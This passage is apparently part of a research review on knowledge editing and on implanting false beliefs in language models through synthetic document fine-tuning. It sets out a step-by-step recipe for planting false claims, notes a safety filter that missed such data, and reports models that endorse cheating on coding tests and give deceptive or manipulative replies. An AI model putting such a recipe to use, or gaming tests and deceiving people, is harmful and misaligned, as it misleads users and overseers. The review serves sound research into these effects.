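CaKE fine-tunes the model on generated multi-hop questions that use the edited fact, so the model practises the skill the benchmark tests. MCircKE, the researchers' own method, finds the connections between attention heads and MLPs that matter most for a multi-hop question, then trains only the components those connections link. It needs no multi-hop training examples, but finding the connections requires a multi-hop question, so someone must decide in advance which consequences matter. The GPT-2 XL scores may also reflect gaps in what that model knew before editing, because Zhong and colleagues checked that GPT-J knew the unedited facts but did not check GPT-2 XL.

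*SUIT* (2025) reports RippleEdits results for 100 edits to popular subjects. AlphaEdit scored 21.0% on logical generalisation and 48.2% on the first kind of composition, while *SUIT*'s own method scored 25.7% and 49.7%. Both methods, as well as MEMIT, scored zero on the second kind of composition, probably because those questions describe the edited subject without naming it and these editors attach the new answer to the name. Cohen and colleagues reported much higher scores for ROME and MEMIT on the same test, which suggests that the result also depends heavily on the set-up.

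*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates two-hop questions by whether the edit supplies the first fact or the second, and tests each fact alone. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) builds a knowledge graph around each edit and uses logical rules to generate questions, starting from MQuAKE's true updates and the multilingual benchmark MLaKE.

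### Facts that change when they should not

An edit should also leave most related facts unchanged. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, used RippleEdits to measure both the changes that should follow from an edit and the loss of facts that should stay the same. On average across five editors, GPT-J made 62.5% of the expected changes but lost 64.7% of the facts it should have kept. With AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect old knowledge, the figures were 66.8% and 71.2%.

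The researchers then grouped the edits by key overlap in the edited layer. Facts that should have stayed the same changed more often when they overlapped more with the edited fact. For facts that should have changed, moderate overlap was associated with better results, but very high overlap was sometimes associated with worse results when the new answers differed. Overlap therefore seems to contribute to both the wanted and the unwanted changes, though the evidence is only correlational because nobody varied the overlap directly.

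Editing a fact can also affect facts that have no logical connection to it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, call this a ripple effect in hidden space. They took about 30,000 Wikidata facts and linked those with similar representations in the model, regardless of topic. After each set of edits, they measured the change in perplexity, which rises as the model assigns a statement a lower probability. They report that even the best existing editor severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. Retraining the model on the most affected facts reduced the effect by 54.75%.

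Their detailed results give only mixed support for similarity as the cause. After 50 closely related edits with ROME, perplexity rose by an average of 82 for the facts most similar to the edited ones and by 90 for unrelated facts. By then ROME may have damaged the model so widely that similarity no longer made much difference. Kaplan and colleagues deliberately varied similarity in their experiments with invented place names, so their results are better evidence that it matters.

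### What else would be true?

All these tests assume that someone knows what should follow from a false fact. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody does. A model that learns only that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots has no basis for concluding whether both were American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. If the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo missions might have brought back cheese and called it rock, or history might have gone differently in ways that nobody can list. A sentence such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes without the source or evidence that people would use to decide what else to revise.

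The WALL-E question has this problem. James Watt died in 1819, and the film came out in 2008. In a world where Watt created it, he may well never have worked at the University of Glasgow, but MQuAKE's answer assumes that he did. Likewise, if Dawkins wrote *Misery*, he might also have written *Carrie*, or Stephen King might be his pen name.

One response is to build a small world in which the right amount of change is known. Hase and colleagues generated 204 million tokens of simple statements from Wikidata facts, in which some properties depend on others. Where people studied, for example, affects their likely occupation. They trained a transformer with 83 million weights on this text and compared it with a Bayesian model that counts the same statements. If $n_o$ is the number of times the text gives answer $o$ for subject $s$ and relation $r$, the Bayesian model's probability is

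$$P(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + n_o}{\sum_{o'} (1 + n_{o'})}$$

For an occupation, it averages over the places where the person may have studied:

$$P(\text{occupation}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{occupation} \mid \text{school})\,P(\text{school})$$

In an invented example, 80% of school A's graduates and 10% of school B's are architects, and a model assigns a 90% probability to someone having attended A and 10% to B. The probability that this person is an architect is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If an edit raises the probability of B to 95%, the probability that the person is an architect should fall to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135. The Bayesian model treats an edit as a stated amount of new evidence, so it can calculate exactly how much each related belief should change.

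Hase and colleagues edited their transformer with a small LoRA update. The table shows how often it agreed with the Bayesian model's best answer in cases where the edit should also change a dependent fact:

| Fact | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| Same relation, other subjects | 91% | 90% |
| Dependent relation, other subjects | 98% | 98% |

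In one case, an edit changed where Grace Stone Coates studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new school but did not update the occupation. It also did not accept the statement that the new fact "is true", although its training text included many sentences of that form.

The experiment used one editing method on a very small model, which handled "not", "and" and "or" poorly even before the edits. A larger model might do better. The Bayesian standard also depends on which properties the researchers allowed to affect each other, so it defines the correct changes only for their artificial world.

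### Consequences that leave no choice

The objection is weaker against questions whose answers follow from the meaning of the words. For example, if Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's sibling, and a fact about Prince is also a fact about Prince Roger Nelson. Hase and colleagues themselves distinguish the consequences they test, which are only probable, from those in RippleEdits and MQuAKE, which they describe as having probability 1.

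Some of the rules used to derive an edit's consequences do not always hold. Cheng, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing*, find rules in Wikidata automatically and use them to add the consequences of an edit as further edits. One of their examples is that the wife of Tom's father is Tom's mother, but she could be his stepmother. Another is that when Tom moves from Amazon to Twitter, his boss changes from Jeff Bezos to Elon Musk. Cheng and colleagues allow for such exceptions by giving each rule a reliability score between 0 and 1. RippleEdits has a similar problem, because one of its rules derives a person's mother from a sibling's mother, which fails for half-siblings. Cohen and colleagues also use Prince's mother as an example of a fact that a new sibling should not affect.

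The citizenship question falls in between. If Dawkins wrote *Misery*, its author must have Dawkins's citizenship. The answer "British" also assumes that Dawkins's own citizenship stays the same, which is natural but not logically necessary. A test could avoid this assumption by asking the edited model both "What is the citizenship of the author of Misery?" and "What is the citizenship of Richard Dawkins?" and checking that the answers agree. For questions that the edit leaves open, such as who wrote *Carrie* if King is a pen name, "unknown" may be the best answer, and a benchmark that accepts only a name would mark it wrong.

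## How far a model comes to believe a false fact

Training on one sentence, or editing one fact, often leaves a model's related answers unchanged. Synthetic document fine-tuning is meant to change those answers too. Researchers train the model on thousands of varied generated documents, all written as if the false claim were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues ask whether the model then uses a claim trained this way as it uses facts from its original training.

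### From one sentence to 40,000 documents

Their procedure has five steps:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then come up with specific documents of each type, and then write them.
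3. Have a model criticise and revise each document once.
4. Put the same tag at the top of every document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Fine-tune a chat model with LoRA to predict all this text, leaving the tag out of the loss.

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim. At about 500 tokens each, that is 20 million tokens, which cost roughly $80 to generate.

For *Misery*, the description might explain why Dawkins, a biologist, wrote a thriller and what King was working on at the time. The documents could then include a book review, a radio interview and a list of Dawkins's works. Some would name Dawkins before the title and others after it, so the training would cover both the reworded question and the reversed one. The description also partly answers an objection from Hase and colleagues, that nobody knows what else would be true if a false claim were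 true. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the length of a year might or might not change, and the documents can specify which.

The tag and the web pages limit a side effect that resembles priming. Without them, a model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug in advice about careers in health policy. With the tag, the model can learn to predict the topic after the tag rather than everywhere. Models trained this way brought up the implanted topic much less often, though still somewhat more than the original model.

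### Cakes at 450°F

The study covers 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of the event |
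| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B and compared fine-tuning on documents with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive instructions to put before the conversation, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they turned each clause of the claim's description into a one-sentence edit.

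One of the claims is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (232°C). The usual temperature is 350°F (177°C). The tests for this claim show how far some of the questions are from the training text:

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Practical task | Write the code for a smart oven |
| Causal implication | Which safety rules about heat does a commercial bakery need? |
| Rough estimate | How much does a bakery spend on maintaining its equipment? |
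| Self-scrutiny | Answer after being told that recent training included something false |
| Critique | Find the errors in a text that recommends 450°F |
| Debate | Defend an answer for four turns against a model that argues for the truth |

Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth better. The researchers left out answers that were too ambiguous to judge, so the score can be high even when many answers are unclear. In an invented example, if 40 out of 100 answers fit the false claim, 10 fit the truth and 50 are unclear, the score is 40/(40 + 10) = 80%.

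Models trained on documents and models given a prompt both used most of the false claims, though not the egregious ones, in practical tasks and in questions several steps away from the claim. The cake model, for instance, based its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget on ovens that run at 450°F. A model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models trained only on English documents also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

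AlphaEdit did poorly on all these tests. It often installed one part of a claim, or one consequence, without the rest. Adding many differently worded edits for each clause did not consistently help. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit because it needs a short subject and a short answer, and a claim such as "the amendment passed by a surprisingly narrow margin of 52% to 48%" does not fit that form well.

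One test gives a better comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers kept the number of texts at 40,000 and varied only how much they differed from one another. At one extreme, all the texts were paraphrases of the description. These worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but the varied documents did much better on indirect ones. Paraphrasing a claim is therefore enough to get the model to state it, but the model is more likely to use the claim elsewhere if it has read about it in many settings.

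For the most recent events, a model's agreement with the false version is weak evidence that the training worked, because the original model already found many of these versions plausible. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the false versions often said that these had not happened.

### Under challenge

Prompting and document training gave similar results on indirect questions, but different results when the researchers challenged the model. In one test, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". Prompted models often returned to the truth, while models trained on documents mostly kept to the false claim. In debates, some of the document-trained models tried to convince their opponent with details from the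 invented world.

Longer reasoning made little difference either. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason before it answers, on six of the claims and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, beyond which it only repeated itself. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about cakes, it noted that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. Slocum and colleagues point out that current training may not teach models to question what they have learned, so a future model might make better use of the same amount of reasoning.

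Belief in the egregious claims was less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. The true law was evidently still in its weights, and which law the model used depended on the form of the question.

### Reading truth from internal vectors

A model might state a claim and still represent it differently from claims it treats as true. To check, the researchers trained probes on the model's internal vectors for ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted claims. After training on documents, the probes usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most blatantly false claims.

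However, prompting had the same effect on the probe results, even though prompted models often dropped the claim when challenged. This kind of probe therefore can't distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one that depends on the prompt.

The researchers also ran a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the claims about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events.

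A probe that can detect implanted false facts doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them, since it may be picking up something else about the training text. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and part of the probe's signal came from features for how normal a text is. The implanted true facts were meant to rule out such cues, but they can't do so completely if only the documents about false facts described their subject as surprising.

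### What "belief" means here

In this work, a model believes a claim to the degree that it treats the claim like knowledge from its original training. This means that the model uses the claim in other contexts, maintains it when challenged, and represents it the way it represents true statements. The definition doesn't cover whether a model has convictions in the human sense. Belief can also be partial, so the gravity model can believe the false law when it solves a problem and disbelieve it when it reviews a text.

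Direct questions are poor evidence of belief, because a model can pass them by pretending. When Slocum and colleagues told a model that had not been fine-tuned to pretend that a claim was true, it scored well on open questions and multiple choice. Its scores fell when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Models trained on documents did much better under that instruction, which suggests that they are not just pretending.

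A false belief may still differ from real knowledge even if the model passes all the behavioural tests. Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents that presented cheating on coding tests as acceptable, and the model then endorsed this view under questioning and in debate. But when later training rewarded such cheating, the model also began to deceive and cause harm in unrelated test situations, whereas putting the same view in the prompt during that training prevented this. Jose and Stastny were trying to change the model's attitude to cheating, which it already associated with bad behaviour, so the result may not apply to a plain fact such as who wrote a book.

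### What makes the documents work

The documents do not need to look realistic for a model to believe the false fact. Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that contained contradictions, vague wording and placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then had a model fix one kind of fault at a time. Belief rose substantially when the documents agreed with the description of the false fact and stated it clearly. Making them more realistic mattered much less. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, made no clear difference.

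Labelling every document as false lowered belief only for the egregious claims, although the model could easily recognise the warning when asked about it. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) also found that fine-tuning on documents that flag a claim as false can make models believe the claim. This fits the training loss, which rewards the model for predicting the rest of a document whether or not it opens with a warning. A developer who trains a model on articles that debunk a rumour might therefore spread the rumour.

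Models usually began to adopt a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Egregious claims needed more, and depended more on the documents being different from one another. For one such claim, agreement on open questions was 80% after a single pass through 40,000 documents, but 50% after the same number of training steps on 2,000 repeated documents.

The best predictor of how well a claim was implanted was how plausible the model found it before fine-tuning. The researchers measured this with multiple-choice questions, comparing the probabilities the model gave to the false and true options. This measure explained about 60% of the variation in most of the belief scores across the 24 claims. The model's own plausibility ratings, from 1 to 10, predicted much less. By the multiple-choice measure, the Dawkins claim would probably be hard to implant because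 it contradicts a well-known fact, though one connected to fewer other facts than the law of gravity is.

In model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models believed the false claims at least as much as smaller ones. GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested, also adopted them readily after training only on generated conversations, the one kind of training OpenAI's service allowed. These models are now old, and the researchers developed their procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, so newer models may respond differently.

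### Related claims and the line between true and false

If documents can make a model treat a false claim as true, they might also disturb its other knowledge. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, looks for such changes with a simple probe. Let $\mu_{\text{true}}$ and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ be the model's average internal vectors for true and false statements. For a statement with vector $x$, the probe's estimate that it is true is

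$$p(x) = \sigma\big((\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}})^\top x\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The study trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights on one of three egregious claims, using documents from earlier work. It then tested claims that should become likelier as a result. For a newly discovered dwarf planet, one such claim was that schools had updated their science curricula. The table shows how the average estimates changed in the larger model:

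| False claim in the documents | Claim itself | Related claims | Negations of related claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| A new dwarf planet discovered in 2024 | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| The results of sums depend on where one is | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

Only the claim about sums clearly changed the estimates for related claims in the expected direction. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimates for related claims rose in all three cases, but so did those for some unrelated statements, which should have stayed the same.

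This test measures something different from the indirect questions that the 70-billion-parameter model answered successfully, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. A model may use a baking temperature when it writes about ovens without rating every related sentence as more likely. The related claims also did not follow with certainty, and each set contained only 20. The probe scored the dwarf planet claim at 0.85 before any training, so its scores are only a rough guide to what the model would say.

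The study also compared 40 plainly true and false statements, such as that the Great Wall is in China or that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. In the 8-billion model, the gap between their average estimates changed as follows:

| Training text | Gap between true and false |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Cakes, 40,000 documents | 0.78 |
| Dwarf planet, 60,000 documents | 0.73 |
| Location-dependent sums, 80,000 documents | 0.67 |
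| Conversations about booking trips | 0.88 |
| Conversations with a helpful assistant | 0.89 |
| Ordinary mathematics problems | 0.75 |

The gap narrowed after every set of false documents and stayed the same after both sets of conversations. The study interprets this as a sign that training on falsehoods weakens the model's distinction between true and false. But ordinary mathematics problems narrowed the gap by 0.13, almost as much as the average of 0.15 for the false claims. The effect was also larger when there were more documents, so the topic or the amount of unfamiliar text could explain much of it. Documents of the same kind that state true facts would be a better control.

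After training on false documents, the larger model's average estimate for the plainly false statements stayed at 0.03 or 0.04, so the model was not accepting falsehoods in general. The gap between its estimates for true and false statements narrowed because the estimates for true statements fell.

### Made-up answers on other subjects

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, found a much larger effect. Unlearning means making a model forget chosen information, here facts about 200 public figures. One can lower the probability of the true text, train the model to refuse such questions, or train it on false answers that replace the true ones. The researchers compared these approaches on HaluEval, a test of made-up content on unrelated subjects. The table gives the share of results without such content, and a range covers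 several methods:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 81.9% |
| Make the true text less likely | 65.7–66.2% | 77.2–79.5% |
| Refuse to answer | 85.1–91.8% | 71.5–76.4% |
| Give false answers | 38.2–45.4% | 33.5–70.6% |

In Llama, every method that used false answers did far worse than the others. In Mistral, the best false-answer method scored 70.6%, almost as high as the worst refusal method at 71.5%. Llama's scores rose after training on refusals, probably because the test rewards refusals, so the scores don't measure truthfulness alone.

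Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to a general habit of fabrication, but their false training texts also contradicted each other. One might say that Stephen King was born in Beijing and another that he was born in Tokyo. To see what such conflicts do, the researchers compared the weight changes that different texts called for. If $g(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on text $x$, two texts $x$ and $x'$ pull the weights in opposing directions when

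$$\frac{g(x)^\top g(x')}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(x')\rVert} < 0$$

Nearly half of the pairs of false texts conflicted, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true ones. The researchers then gave each person one consistent false biography and checked every text against it. The conflicts almost disappeared, and the model forgot more of the true facts. Its accuracy on them fell to 37.6%, compared with 48.8% when the texts conflicted. Its accuracy on facts it should have kept was about the same, at 56.6% and 57.2%.

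The main hallucination results don't include this consistent version, so they can't separate the damage caused by the falsehoods from the damage caused by the contradictions. The distinction matters for synthetic documents, which follow a single description.

### Misinformation that stayed within its topic

An older experiment found almost no spread. Fore, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on climate change questions paired with false answers. When the model was tested on climate questions with true reference answers, the share of its replies that matched the truth fell from 59.7% to 31.4%, and the share that contradicted it rose from 6.4% to 41.6%. Some false replies were crude, such as calling global warming a hoax, but others were harder to recognise as false, such as the claim that sea levels had risen only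 4.2 millimetres since 1993.

On unrelated questions about the world, matching replies fell by 6.8 percentage points and contradictions rose by 6. The researchers call this essentially no loss, and concluded from reading the replies that most changes were in style. Llama 3 8B showed no loss on these questions, but they trained it with LoRA, and it also learned less of the misinformation.

This is good evidence that a model can give many false answers on one topic and mostly true ones elsewhere, but weaker evidence that nothing else changed. Some of the unrelated questions were as easy as where the Eiffel Tower is, and Kaplan and colleagues found that models first lose the facts they know less reliably. The false claims were also common, and the model had probably read them before, so learning them may have required smaller changes than learning invented biographies.

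The two studies used different models, amounts of training and tests, so they don't directly contradict each other. Neither included a control trained on the same amount of new but true information. Kaplan and colleagues showed that such training also does damage, so an experiment would have to find more damage from false information to show that falsehood has an effect.

### Repeating a claim while still holding the truth

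Training on false answers might also change how a model behaves while leaving its knowledge largely intact. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, on harmless but wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. After training on slightly wrong mathematics answers, the model gave misaligned replies, such as dishonest or manipulative ones, to 4% of unrelated questions. Training on the most absurd answers raised the share above 60%, while the model's general abilities stayed about the same.

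They then changed one fact at a time, using 12 facts that the model knew well. One version of the training data came from a model told to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. Another came from a model that had read a coherent account of a world in which the claim was true. The researchers removed these instructions before training, so the fine-tuned model saw only questions and answers. To measure how much of the true belief survived, they used a truth probe with score $s$:

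$$b = \frac{\bar s_{\text{true}} - \bar s_{\text{false}}}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ on unrelated prompts}}$$

A large $b$ means that the model still represents the old fact as true, and a negative $b$ means that it represents the false claim as more true than the old fact. All the models trained on the first version stated the false claim, but those with a higher $b$ tended to give more misaligned replies. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. For 11 of the 12 facts, the coherent story led to fewer misaligned replies than the plain assertion, and it usually made $b$ negative.

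The true versions of the data caused no such change in behaviour, but the model already knew what they taught, so this result can't show whether the change came from the falsehood or from learning something new. Comparing the two false versions is more informative because both taught the same claim. The comparison suggests that a false fact harms a model's behaviour more when the model repeats it without adopting it. In the running example, a model that says "Dawkins" while its internal vectors still favour King would be more worrying than one that had adopted the false claim.

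A coherent story resembles synthetic documents, so document training might be relatively safe in this respect for plausible claims and less safe for egregious ones, where the old fact tends to survive. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test this. In their experiments, a standard safety filter would not have warned a developer about the training data. It flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset and did not distinguish the more harmful version from the less harmful one.
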